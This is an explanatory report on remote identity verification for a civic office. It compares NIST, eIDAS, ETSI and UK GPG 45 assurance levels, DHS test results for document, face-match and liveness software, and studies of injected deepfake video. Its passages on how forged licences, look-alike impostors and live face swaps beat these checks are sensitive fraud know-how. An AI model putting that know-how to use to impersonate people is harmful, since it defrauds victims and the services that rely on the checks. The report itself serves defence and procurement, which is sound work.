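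NIST's text is inconsistent about how much of the evidence the provider must tie to the applicant at IAL3. The detailed requirements cover only the strongest piece of evidence, while the summary of the levels covers all of it. A provider that ties every piece to the applicant satisfies both.

NIST intends IAL3 to resist advanced forgery, theft and social engineering, and also repudiation, where someone later denies having enrolled. The stored biometric helps settle such disputes, but it also gives the provider more sensitive data to protect.

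Someone who stays at home can therefore reach IAL2 at most, no matter how many documents she has or how good her camera is. The agent can be remote, though. NIST accepts a kiosk where the applicant talks to the agent over video, as long as the provider controls and protects the equipment, the scanners are built in, and the agent can see everything the applicant does during the checks. A kiosk in a branch library could qualify, but a video call on Brandt's own laptop would not, because whoever is using the laptop could feed false video into the call.

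Brandt would need to visit the kiosk only once to enrol, and could then log in from her kitchen with an account proofed at IAL3. An election office that rated the impact of false ballots as High could still let people vote from home, but each voter would first have to visit a kiosk or counter. People who cannot travel would be the hardest to enrol, and they are often the people the office wanted remote voting for.

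### What the error limits cover

NIST limits both the error rates of any automated checks a provider uses and how much worse a face matcher may perform for any demographic group.

The limit on accepting impostors is 1 in 10,000 for a face matcher, 7% for attacks with fakes such as masks, and 10% for document software, so the number who get through depends heavily on the attacker's method. Suppose 1,000 impostors try to pass as residents and every component performs exactly at its limit. If they present stolen genuine licences and their own faces, the matcher will probably accept none of them (1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1). If they all use the same kind of mask, up to about 70 will get through. If they forge licences with the residents' details and their own photographs, the document software will accept 100, and the face matcher and liveness check will then pass nearly all of those.

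That 10% is also an average over the forgeries the tester used, so a skilled forger may succeed more often. Requiring another piece of evidence helps, since the forger would also need to control Brandt's phone or fake another document. Comparing the selfie with the portrait in the issuer's records would help even more, but NIST does not require it.

NIST requires agents who compare faces or inspect documents to have training and an assessment every year, but it sets no numerical limit on their errors. An office choosing between software and video agents will therefore have published error rates for the software but probably not for the agents.

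NIST also requires providers to have independent organisations periodically test their face matching and liveness detection, but it only recommends independent testing for document software. Providers must publish the results for document software whether or not the testing is independent. Because the limit for forged documents is the loosest, an office should ask who tested the document software and which forgeries they used.

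### The ban on quiz questions

NIST bans verifying people with quiz questions at every identity assurance level, no matter how many answers the applicant gets right. Knowing a Social Security number does not prove an applicant's identity either, though a provider may collect one to find the right record.

Providers may still use knowledge-based authentication (KBA) for fraud control. They might ask Brandt which county she lived in ten years ago, and look more closely at her application if she answers wrongly. If she answers correctly, she still has to return a code, log in to an account or pass a face check. A vendor that accepts a quiz as verification when a selfie fails is not offering IAL2.

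### Rules on injected and forged media

NIST lists controls on injection attacks and forged media among the main changes since the 2017 version. These controls apply to every kind of remote proofing that uses a camera, whether the applicant is photographing a document, taking a selfie or talking to an agent.

Some controls are mandatory. The provider must use technical means to gain confidence that the images come from a genuine sensor, for example by detecting a virtual camera, software that imitates a phone, or a phone whose built-in restrictions the owner has removed. It must analyse all submitted media for signs of forgery, and test any automated detector on fake and genuine media. It must also use encrypted connections on which the applicant's device has authenticated the server. An agent who attends by video needs training to notice signs of forgery such as delays, poor synchronization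 and inconsistent skin tone. The session must include unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and her face.

NIST also recommends, but does not require, that providers authenticate the camera or have the device attest to its own condition, look for traces of known deepfake tools, use passive detection of forged media whenever they capture an image, and have people review the software's decisions. Attestation is the most direct defense against an injection attack because it gives evidence about the device instead of looking for flaws in the picture. Requiring it, however, would probably exclude people with older phones or ordinary desktop computers.

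NIST does not set a maximum miss rate for the forgery detector. A provider could comply with a detector that missed half of all deepfakes, as long as it had the other controls and recorded the result. NIST entitles the office to ask what kinds of fakes the provider tested and what share the detector missed. The office can learn more about a product from those figures than from a claim that it complies with the section on forged media, but old test results are a poor guide to how well the detector handles newer face-swapping tools.

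Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to these attacks in some way, even with live document capture and liveness detection. They also say that their wider list of countermeasures is not comprehensive. If one successful deepfake would do serious harm, an office shouldn't rely on the camera alone. NIST lets providers combine pathways, so the office could require both a selfie and a mailed code. Brandt's son would then have to beat the face check, and a stranger with a face swap would have to obtain her mail. However, every applicant would have to wait for a letter.

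### European and British levels

Offices in Europe use other levels, some with similar names. The EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identity defines low, substantial and high levels. In *Policy and security requirements for trust service components providing identity proofing* (2025), the European standards body ETSI defines two levels for companies that issue digital signatures and similar services. The baseline level is for a substantial degree of confidence and the extended level is for a high one. The UK government's *How to prove and verify someone's identity* (2024), also known as GPG 45, describes four levels of confidence.

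| Scheme | Levels | What the levels grade | Where they do not map onto NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU eIDAS regulation | Low, substantial, high | A complete electronic identity, including how its holder logs in | One level covers both proofing and authentication, which NIST grades separately, so "high" does not mean IAL3 |
| ETSI | Baseline, extended | Identity proofing for digital signatures and similar services | Extended is possible from home, but a fully automated check from home needs a digital identity document |
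| UK GPG 45 | Low, medium, high, very high | Confidence in an identity, based on up to five scored checks | KBA can count towards the lower levels, and very high confidence does not always need a visit |

ETSI is stricter than NIST about automation. Under NIST's rules, Brandt can reach IAL2 with a photographed licence, a selfie and a texted code, without human review. ETSI allows a fully automated remote check only if the identity document is digital, such as the signed data in a passport chip, and software compares the applicant's face with the document's photo. A photographed plastic card needs a human check, even at ETSI's baseline level. ETSI also doesn't accept a phone account as the main evidence, which NIST does at IAL1.

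ETSI lets a person at home reach the extended level if the provider uses a suitable mix of software and human checks, or a digital document. It also requires an accredited laboratory to test the provider's defences against presentation and injection attacks every two years, with the first tests due before the end of 2026. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026), the injection tests must follow CEN/TS 18099, a European method for testing defences against injected media. NIST requires no equivalent test method for injection.

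GPG 45 defines its levels by the kinds of impostor they protect against, which may be more useful to a civic office than NIST's general descriptions. Low confidence reduces the risk from invented identities and from strangers. Medium also covers people with private information about the victim, such as someone in the HR department of the victim's employer. High also covers friends and relatives, as well as impostors who do not match the victim's photo, and very high covers people who disguise themselves as the victim with masks or make-up. Checks by GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in service, give medium confidence, according to its guidance for departments, *Checking users' identities*. A department worried about a son applying in his mother's name would need more than those checks.

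A UK provider scores the strength of the evidence, its validity, the identity's history, the risk of fraud and the link to the applicant. It reaches a level when the scores match an approved combination. An electronic identity that the EU rates as "high" gets 3 out of 4 for strength, which is not enough by itself for high confidence.

The UK accepts KBA and NIST does not, but part of the difference is vocabulary. *How to prove and verify someone's identity* classes a code that the provider attaches to a payment into the applicant's bank account as a KBA challenge, while NIST permits the same test as a way to show control of the account. The two disagree in substance about questions with fixed answers, such as an old customer number, which can earn the lowest verification score in the UK but nothing under NIST.

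These details come from version 0.4 of the British guidance. The government released the final text of version 1.0, *How to check someone's identity (1.0)* (2026), in June 2026, and providers seeking certification under version 1.0 of the UK's trust framework for digital verification services have to follow it.

The difference between the schemes is clearest when they are applied to the same check. Suppose a person at home uses her phone to read her passport's chip and take a selfie, and software compares the selfie with the signed portrait on the chip. NIST would grade this as IAL2 at most. It could reach ETSI's extended level if the provider meets the testing requirements. In the UK, it could earn very high confidence if the liveness check is strong and the provider consults more than one independent source about fraud.

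## Testing the document, face match and liveness checks

NIST limits how many errors a provider's checks may make, but an office still needs to know whether the products on sale stay within those limits. The best public evidence comes from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has tested commercial products on volunteers and forged documents. Most of the face matchers met DHS's standards, but few of the liveness checks and only one of the document checks did. The difference is partly due to how each check works.

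### How software inspects a document

When Helen Brandt photographs her licence, the software finds the card in the picture, straightens it and identifies the document type. It then checks that the barcode matches the printed text, compares the fonts and background pattern with genuine examples, and looks for signs of a copy. For instance, a photo of a screen often shows moiré, a rippled pattern that appears when the camera's pixels don't line up with the screen's.

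Many of these checks test whether the details on a document are consistent with each other, which a careful forger can ensure. For example, the two lines of code at the foot of a passport's picture page contain check digits. For a birth date of 14 March 1985, written 850314, the software multiplies the digits in turn by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the products to get 99, and keeps the last digit, 9. If someone alters the date but leaves the old check digit, the two usually won't match. But the rule is public, so a forger can calculate the new digit. A forger can also generate a licence barcode that matches the details printed on the front.

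A hologram is harder to fake because it changes as the card tilts. One photo records only one angle, so some researchers analyse video of the card instead, as in *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (2026). Other security features show up only under ultraviolet or infrared light. Microblink, one of the vendors, reports in *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* that before DHS tested document software, it confirmed its samples with government equipment that examines a card under several kinds of light. Brandt's phone can't do that, so the software has less information than a border officer would.

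### How a face matcher reaches a score

The matcher first finds and crops both faces, which is harder for the licence because its portrait is small, printed and often overlaid with a security pattern. A neural network then turns each face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network on many photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not.

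Systems often score the similarity of two templates *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With invented templates of three numbers, Brandt's selfie might be (3, 4, 0) and her licence portrait (4, 3, 0). The products add up to 24 and each vector has a length of 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A stranger's selfie of (0, 3, 4) would score 9/25, or 0.36, against the same portrait. A threshold of 0.7 would accept Brandt and reject the stranger.

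To set the threshold, the developer compares many pairs of photos, each showing two different people, and picks the score that only 1 pair in 10,000 exceeds. That score depends on who the people are. If the pairs are random, many will be as dissimilar as a young man and an old woman, and any decent matcher rejects those. An impostor who chooses a victim of his own age, sex and ethnic background will tend to score higher, so he has a better chance than 1 in 10,000 of getting through.

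### How liveness detection works

Passive liveness detection checks an ordinary selfie or short video for texture and depth cues. A printout loses fine skin detail and adds ink dots, a screen adds glare and moiré, and a mask may reflect light too evenly. A real nose is closer to the camera than the ears, so it shifts more in the picture as the phone moves, while everything in a flat photograph shifts together. Phones with a depth sensor can measure the face's shape directly.

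Active liveness detection asks Brandt to make movements, such as turning her head or bringing the phone closer, in an unpredictable order. An ordinary recording of her can't follow the instructions, but a man wearing a mask of her face can, and so can live face-swapping software. Another method flashes a random sequence of colours on the phone's screen and checks that they reflect off the face in the right order, with the shading of a solid object. Bright sunlight can drown out those reflections.

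Every extra cue gives a genuine user another way to fail. Brandt may misread an instruction or sit in a room too dark for the camera to pick up skin texture. Vendors therefore have to decide how much doubt to tolerate, which affects their test results.

### What a laboratory pass covers

Vendors of liveness detection often advertise that a laboratory has tested their product to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard whose error rates, APCER and BPCER, appear in the table above. The standard sets out how to test and report results, but it does not set a passing score. A tester makes several kinds of fake, presents each one repeatedly, and reports the APCER for each kind separately, along with the BPCER for genuine people.

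"Level 1" and "Level 2" are the laboratories' terms for how much effort goes into the fakes, and are not grades in the standard. Level 1 generally covers cheap fakes that anybody could make from a photo of the victim, such as a printout or a picture on a screen. Level 2 covers fakes that take more money, time and skill, such as a realistic mask. A pass at either level does not show how often impostors get through in real use.

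If a laboratory tries 300 fakes and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a product that accepts 1% of fakes would reject all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99^300). Real attackers also look for a fake that works. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022), an overview of the field, points out that an attacker in an online identity check can try repeatedly, cheaply and in private.

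A laboratory result may also be a poor guide to how often a system rejects genuine users. The vendor Identy.io reports 0% errors in laboratory tests at Levels 1 and 2 in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). But in the DHS test named in that press release's title, its system rejected 6% of genuine people.

Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on images that NIST had kept secret. Algorithms from several developers detected printed photos, replayed images and flexible silicone masks well, but every algorithm had high error rates on some other kinds of fake, even though public documents had described every kind in the test and developers could have prepared for them. The study covered only software that analyses ordinary pictures, so its results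 do not apply to checks that use depth sensors, requested movements or coloured light.

Howard and colleagues call this a technology test, because it runs software on a fixed set of stored images. It is cheap and repeatable, but it cannot show how people behave in front of a phone. In a scenario test, volunteers go through a simulated check, and an operational test measures a service in real use. Howard and colleagues also warn against testing with public image sets, since developers may have trained their products on the same pictures.

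### The Homeland Security tests

DHS runs scenario tests at its Maryland Test Facility, with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST as partners. The Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) was followed by the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which ran tests from July 2025 to January 2026. Both covered face matching, documents and liveness in separate tracks. In RIVR, DHS set a threshold on each measure for an acceptable system and a stricter goal for a very good one.

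DHS publishes the results under code names such as DVS 6 or PAD-A 5. Several vendors have since announced which code name is theirs, but those announcements are advertising, so this section uses the code names. The table counts the systems that fell short in each track, based on reports by the trade news site Biometric Update.

| Check | Systems tested | Accepted too many impostors or fakes | Rejected too many genuine people or documents | Met every threshold |
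|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 16 | 9, for impostors who resemble the victim | At least 3 | 10 |
| Document | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Ten face matchers could meet every threshold even though nine did badly against similar impostors because the thresholds did not include that harder test.

### Face matching: good, except against look-alikes

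In the face-match track, 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten systems met every threshold, and five of those also met all the goals. The weaker systems struggled mostly with the licence rather than the selfie, and Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that some had trouble cropping the portrait from the card. Three systems rejected more than half of the genuine pairs, which Yevgeniy Sirotin, a researcher at the test facility, said might be due to their configuration.

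In this test, a "look-alike" was an impostor demographically similar to the victim. On the median system, look-alikes succeeded 11 times as often as random impostors. At that ratio, a matcher that accepts 1 random impostor in 10,000 would accept about 1 look-alike in 900. A thief with 100 licences stolen from demographically similar people would have roughly a 10% chance of matching at least one of them with his own face, assuming the comparisons are independent. Siblings and twins would presumably succeed more often, but the published results cover only demographic similarity.

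Even a system that met all the goals was weaker at telling similar people apart. One of the five vendors says its product made 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons of similar people, or 1 in 5,000. An office should ask a vendor for its false match rate on similar people as well as its overall rate.

The earlier demonstration had much the same result. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that similar impostors were 10 times as successful as random ones, and that 55% of the errors occurred in extracting a usable face from the document. Nine of 16 systems had a false non-match rate below 1%. The two rounds had almost the same number of volunteers (1,633 and 1,632), so they may share images, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

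### Documents: the weakest check

The document track tested whether software could tell genuine state licences and identity cards from forgeries supplied in collaboration with a DHS investigations laboratory. It measured false acceptances, false rejections and a "system error rate". According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system, DVS 6, met the thresholds for all three measures.

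DVS 5 wrongly rejected 0.6% of genuine documents, the lowest rate of any system, but it accepted 13.8% of forgeries. If 1,000 people tried to register for a council hearing with similar forged licences, about 138 would pass the document check. DVS 3 accepted fewer than 5.7% of forgeries, but it rejected too many genuine documents and was the only system to miss the threshold for system errors.

DVS 4 did worse than chance. It rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted more than 10% of forgeries, so a forged licence was over three times as likely as a real one to pass. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement, says that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. Microblink sells a competing product, but the figures for DVS 4 make the claim easier to believe.

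Accounts differ on which documents DHS used. Biometric Update mentions cards from Maryland and California, while Microblink describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC. The difference matters because accuracy in RIVTD, which tested 12 systems on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake cards, depended on the issuing state and the phone. A city clerk should ask how accurate a product is on her state's licences, including old designs that are still valid.

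### Liveness: security at a price

Active and passive systems failed in different ways. Eight of the 12 passive systems met the limit for rejecting genuine people, but only one, PAD-P 9, met the threshold for attacks. It accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine people. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that only two others came close to the attack threshold.

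Three of the six active systems met the attack threshold. PAD-A 2 stopped every attack, but it rejected 6% of genuine people, above the 5% limit. PAD-A 5 was the only active system to meet every threshold. It accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine people, and the check took 23 seconds on average. If 1,000 residents of Brandt's city registered for a hearing, PAD-A 5 would wrongly reject about 48 of them on the first try, and PAD-P 9 would reject fewer than five.

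PAD-P 9 is good evidence that a passive check can be both safer and easier for users than most active ones. It doesn't show that passive checks are generally better, though, since 11 of the 12 fell short on attacks. The way vendors tuned their products may partly explain this. In the earlier demonstration, DHS asked for a target BPCER of 1%, which Sirotin described as "geared for facilitation", according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. To meet that target, a vendor has to accept more doubtful faces, some of which will be fakes.

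RIVTD had tested six active and 15 passive systems on 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks. The worst system accepted 88% of attacks that used screens and printouts, the cheapest fakes, while the median system accepted 2%. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The typical active system accepted 85% of genuine people, and the typical passive system accepted all of them. RIVR's liveness track also included masks, so comparing its results with RIVTD's low median for attacks doesn't show that products later got worse.

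An office reading vendors' announcements should check which attacks they cover. RIVR sorted its attacks into classes A, B and C, which the vendor Paravision explains in its announcement. Another vendor told Mobile ID World that no attack in classes A and B had beaten its active system. That is a real achievement, but the claim doesn't cover class C.

### The results beside NIST's limits

DVS 4 would fail both of NIST's 10% limits for document software, and DVS 5 would fail the one on forgeries. DVS 3 would pass on forgeries but could fail the other limit because of its high rejection rate. DVS 6 would also pass on forgeries, since it met the RIVR goal that DVS 3 missed at just under 5.7%. The other three accepted too many forgeries for RIVR but might still be under NIST's 10%. That limit comes from DHS, which recommended after RIVTD that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%. It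 probably reflects what the better products could achieve at the time more than what a public service would want.

NIST allows a face matching system to reject at most 1 in 100 genuine pairs. The three systems that rejected more than half would fail that limit, and seven of the 16 systems in RIVTD would have failed it too. NIST's false match limit covers comparisons of different people in general, not look-alikes specifically.

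The liveness results are harder to compare with NIST's 7% limit, because the limit applies to the whole verification system and to each kind of fake separately. If a liveness check accepts less than 7% of each kind, the whole system is also within the limit, since the face matcher can only reject more. PAD-A 2, PAD-A 5 and PAD-P 9 would comply on their reported figures, unless they accepted one kind of fake much more often than the reported rate. The RIVTD system that accepted 88% of screens and printouts would almost certainly fail, because a good photo of Brandt will normally pass the face matcher too.

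NIST sets no limit on how many genuine people a liveness check may reject, so an office has to write its own limit into the contract.

### What the tests leave out

The most important omission from the liveness track is injected video. Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR* reported that the track would cover high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and other impersonation techniques. All the named examples are things an impostor holds up or wears in front of a camera. PAD-A 2's perfect score is therefore little evidence that it would detect someone who bypasses the camera with a face swap.

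The tracks were also separate, so nobody measured how many impostors would beat a complete check, or how many honest people would fail one. The tests don't cover the safeguards around the check either, such as a letter to Brandt's address or a comparison of her portrait with the issuer's records.

Passive liveness systems tend to reject more genuine people in poor light. Howard and colleagues tested nine commercial systems on 634 volunteers, partly because RIVTD had used only well-lit pictures taken under staff supervision. In office light, seven of the nine wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of genuine people on every phone. Only four stayed below 3% when an app took the selfie automatically and nobody helped, and only one did in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

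Because results vary by phone, a test on three models cannot represent the phones a whole city owns. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), participants used their own phones to try checks from five vendors, in random order and without learning which ones they had failed. That design is closer to ordinary use. An office can run a similar test cheaply before buying a product by asking 200 residents with a wide range of phones to try it at home and counting the failures.

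Because the results are anonymous, the clerk also can't look up the product a salesman is offering her. She can ask the vendor for its code name and DHS results, and for the software version and threshold used in the test. If the vendor took part but won't share these, the refusal is useful information.

### AI-generated documents

An image generator can produce a picture of a licence with Brandt's details and another person's face, lying on a realistic kitchen table. With no physical card to photograph, the forger has to get the picture into the check. He can print it or show it on a screen, but this may leave the moiré and flat holograms that document software looks for. Or he can inject it in place of the camera's image. It is unclear from the RIVR results how well products detect such pictures, because DHS took its forgeries from an investigations laboratory and the reports of the results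 do not mention AI-generated ones.

AI also makes it easy to keep trying. If each new picture had a 10% chance of passing, a forger who submitted ten different ones would get at least one through about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). The attempts would not be fully independent, because the software may catch the same flaw every time. But each variation gives him another chance to find a flaw the software misses, which he can then use again under other names. An office should make sure its provider limits attempts by device as well as by name.

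DHS has begun to address the gap by extending the rally to deepfakes and AI-generated IDs, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 21 September 2026). The department opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and for sharing deepfake data. In October, *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Biometric Update, 2026) reported that RIVR-2 would have harder datasets and its own benchmarks, and that DHS planned to name vendors when it published results from the next round, RIVR-3. DHS does not appear to have released any RIVR-2 results by early December 2026, so a vendor that claims to detect AI-generated licences is still relying on its own tests or on a laboratory it has paid.

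## Liveness detection against injected synthetic video

Most of the evidence on liveness detection, including the RIVR results, concerns fakes that an impostor holds up or wears in front of a camera. There is less evidence on impostors who bypass the camera and inject synthetic video, and it is less encouraging. In 2022, researchers got fakes past nearly every commercial service they tried. Newer defences may do better, but the most detailed test of the most promising one used six volunteers.

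### Why a liveness check can miss synthetic video

Much liveness software looks for the marks that a printout or screen leaves in a photograph, such as ink dots or glare. Injected video has none of these marks because it involves no printout or screen.

Checking for movement doesn't help much either. Impostors use two kinds of synthetic video. A face swap replaces the impostor's face in live video with the victim's. Face reenactment animates a photo of the victim with movements from another video. Suppose a woman who wants to testify as Helen Brandt uses a live face swap. When the software prompts her to turn left, she does, and the video shows Brandt's face turning left. The nose shifts correctly against the ears because there is a real head under the false face. The software correctly detects a live person following instructions, but the face belongs to somebody else.

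The face matcher is unlikely to stop her, because the false face comes from a picture of Brandt. In one experiment in *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the face matchers of two commercial services accepted 93% to 100% of synthetic videos as the victim. A defence therefore has to find flaws in the synthetic picture, or evidence that the video did not come from a real camera.

### The 2022 study of commercial services

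Li and colleagues tested the liveness services of six large Chinese technology companies, whose names they withheld. Other businesses pay for these services and build them into their own apps. The researchers assumed the attacker had a single photo of the victim. They made synthetic images and videos with six published methods and counted a fake as successful only if it passed the liveness check, the face match and any deepfake detector.

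| What the user has to do | Services tested | How the most successful fakes did |
|---|---|---|
| Submit one photo | 5 | Over 95% passed on two services |
| Submit a short video | 5 | At least 40% passed on every service, and over 90% on one |
| Read out random digits | 4 | Over 60% passed on one service; another stopped every fake whose lips did not match the digits, but not those whose lips did |
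| Make requested movements | 2 | Up to 80% passed on one service |

Asking users to read out digits or make movements added little security. On one service, more fakes passed when users had to read out digits than when they only had to submit a video. The company said it checked lip movements, but its service accepted videos in which the lips did not move. Longer strings of digits didn't help either. Li and colleagues recommended abandoning checks that use a single photo.

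Only two of the six companies had a deepfake detector. One of these detectors was a weak defence on short videos, passing about 60% of the fakes made with one face-swap method but only 37% of the genuine videos. The genuine videos came from a research collection, so real customers might have passed more often.

The study also tested products from companies outside China. One German company's liveness product had passed tests to ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard for detecting fakes shown to a camera. Synthetic video beat its basic check 84% of the time, and 82% when the user also had to make movements. When Li and colleagues tried ordinary presentation attacks on the Chinese services, hardly any worked. A product can therefore legitimately pass laboratory tests for presentation attacks and still fail against injected video, which those tests do not include.

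In most of these tests, the researchers sent their fakes straight to the company's server, bypassing any protection in the customer's app. They therefore also injected fakes into four finished Chinese apps, using consenting volunteers' accounts. The attacks succeeded on all four apps, which belonged to an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city's public services. The city's app had about 35 million users or downloads.

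Both the products and the face-swap software have changed since the study, so its figures are not current failure rates. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies, one of which announced that it was joining a deepfake-detection project. The study is better evidence about design, because it shows that a person's ability to follow instructions is weak proof of whose face is on the screen.

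### Flaws in the surrounding software

An impostor may not need synthetic video if an app's face check is flawed. For *Living a Lie* (2024), researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) examined 18 libraries that developers use to add face checks to mobile apps. They found security flaws, mostly connected to liveness detection, in more than half of them (11, according to CUHK, 2023). They then scanned 18,096 apps, found 802 that used a library they recognised, and estimated that the flaws affected about 40% of those.

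The study's 40% is the share of products that were vulnerable, so it is not comparable with Li's success rates. The study also shows that a good deepfake detector is useless if an attacker can skip it or change its result. A city should ask for the liveness results and a security test of the whole app, including how the phone reports the check's result to the server.

### The Brno experiment

Gestures might still be useful if they make a face swap produce visible mistakes. Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, tested this in 2026 with three men and three women aged 24 to 51. Each volunteer recorded 6 genuine sessions and 12 attacks, for 108 sessions in total. In the attacks, the researchers used two live face-swap tools to impersonate 24 other people and injected the result in place of the camera's video.

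In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds and then had to perform five to nine gestures in random order, each within a time limit. The gestures included turning or leaning the head, changing expression, covering part of the face with a hand, and combining two of these. An existing deepfake detector, which had not been trained on either of the face-swap tools, scored the video.

The detector's AUC ("area under the curve") is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect detector would have 1. The AUC was 0.878 while the volunteers held still and 0.988 when the researchers averaged the scores over the gestures. The experiment's 72 attacks and 36 genuine sessions make 2,592 possible pairs. The detector would rank the genuine session as more suspicious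 in about 316 of those pairs from the still video, and in about 31 from the gestures.

This is a large improvement, and it held up when the researchers left out each volunteer in turn. But the gestures may not account for all of it. The score for holding still came from two seconds of video, while the score for gestures was an average over at least five separate actions, and an average is generally more reliable with more footage. The study did not include a longer recording of people sitting still, so its results can't separate the effect of moving from the effect of using more footage.

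The results for single types of gesture support this caution, because none was as good as the average over a whole session:

| Type of gesture | AUC against the first tool | AUC against the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Holding still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Combining two actions | 0.932 | 0.867 |

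Most of the differences from holding still are small enough to be chance, but covering part of the face did make the second tool harder to detect. A simple face swap tends to smear when a hand crosses the face. The second tool had a feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them alone, so the hand looks natural and hides part of the fake. Firc and colleagues think this may explain the result but can't be sure, because they never ran the tool with the feature switched off.

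Attack sessions also took a median of about one second longer per gesture than genuine ones, and the gap was clearest when the volunteers had to cover their faces. Timing alone separated attacks from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.732. Part of the delay came from the face-swap software and will shrink as computers get faster. A provider that used timing would also have to avoid penalising residents who move slowly or have a poor connection.

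The complete prototype, which also required users to finish every gesture, accepted two attacks (2.8%) and rejected four genuine sessions (11.1%). If the sessions were independent, the true rates could plausibly be from under 1% to nearly 10% for accepted attacks and from 3% to 26% for rejected genuine sessions. The sessions were not independent, because the same six people recorded all of them, so these ranges are probably too narrow.

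The six-person test is inconclusive for other reasons too. All six volunteers were from one broad ethnic group, sat in daylight, and were 51 or younger. The researchers also discarded sessions in which the volunteer ran out of time, without recording how many. In a public service, those sessions would count as rejections, so the real rate could be higher than 11.1%. A city that used this prototype for 1,000 speakers at its hearings should expect to turn away at least 100 of them on the first try.

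The experiment supports combining random gestures with a detector, but it does not give a city a reliable error rate or show which gestures work best.

### Detecting a virtual camera

Some providers examine the source of the video instead of the picture. When Brandt opens the check in her browser, the web page can request a different picture size or frame rate from her camera and measure the response. A physical camera usually needs time to adjust. A virtual camera, which is software, often responds faster or reports a change that never happened.

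Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual camera detection*, trained software on such measurements from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. They work for Verigram, which develops these checks. When set to accept 10% of virtual cameras, the software rejected 14.6% of genuine users. At 1%, it rejected 68.3% of genuine users, and at 0.1%, it rejected 91.7%.

The researchers call the first setting balanced, but a city that used it as a pass-or-fail test would turn away about one honest resident in seven. They say training on more data gave noticeably better results. Since the test is one of several checks, a provider could use it at a lenient setting and send suspicious cases to a trained agent.

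This method covers only virtual cameras, so it misses an attacker who replaces the video elsewhere in the system. It may also penalise people with unusual equipment. The researchers collected 225 attacks but only 9 genuine sessions from computers running Linux, which few people use at home. Software trained on that data could easily treat Linux itself as a sign of fraud.

### Using the phone's motion sensors

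A person taking a selfie lifts the phone, steadies it and lowers it. The phone's motion sensors record this, so a provider can check whether the movement matches the video. Brandt doesn't have to do anything extra, and she can pass even in a dark kitchen.

Rantahalvari and colleagues collected 375 such recordings from 30 people. They didn't inject any video. Instead, they made stand-ins for attacks and tested whether software could tell them from genuine selfies:

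- In six recordings the phone lay on a table or in a mount, facing another screen. Several methods caught all six.
- In eleven recordings somebody held the phone up to another screen. The best method accepted two of them, or 18.2%.
- In eighteen recordings the movement was genuine, but the researchers shifted the time of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds to imitate a delay. The best method still accepted 67.8%.

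The perfect score on the first group means little, since a method that missed a third of such attacks would still catch all six about 9% of the time. The method that did best on the second group was not the best on the third. All 30 people were sitting down and used the same model of phone, so it is unclear how well the software would work for someone standing or using an older phone.

An attacker can inject video into a phone while holding it naturally, so the phone's motion is real even though the face is fake. Rantahalvari and colleagues therefore treat motion as extra evidence, which might catch a careless attacker or one who emulates a phone on a computer.

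### Registered photos and deepfake detectors

Deepfake detectors learn from examples, so a detector can be very good at catching familiar fakes but miss new ones. Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025) tried to make detection more robust by also using a trusted photo of the person that the provider already has, in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*.

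An ordinary face matcher checks whether a selfie is similar enough to the reference photo. One detection method instead compares each frame of a video with the photo and with the frame before it. A real face should give fairly steady similarity scores, while a synthetic one may drift or flicker in ways that a viewer wouldn't notice.

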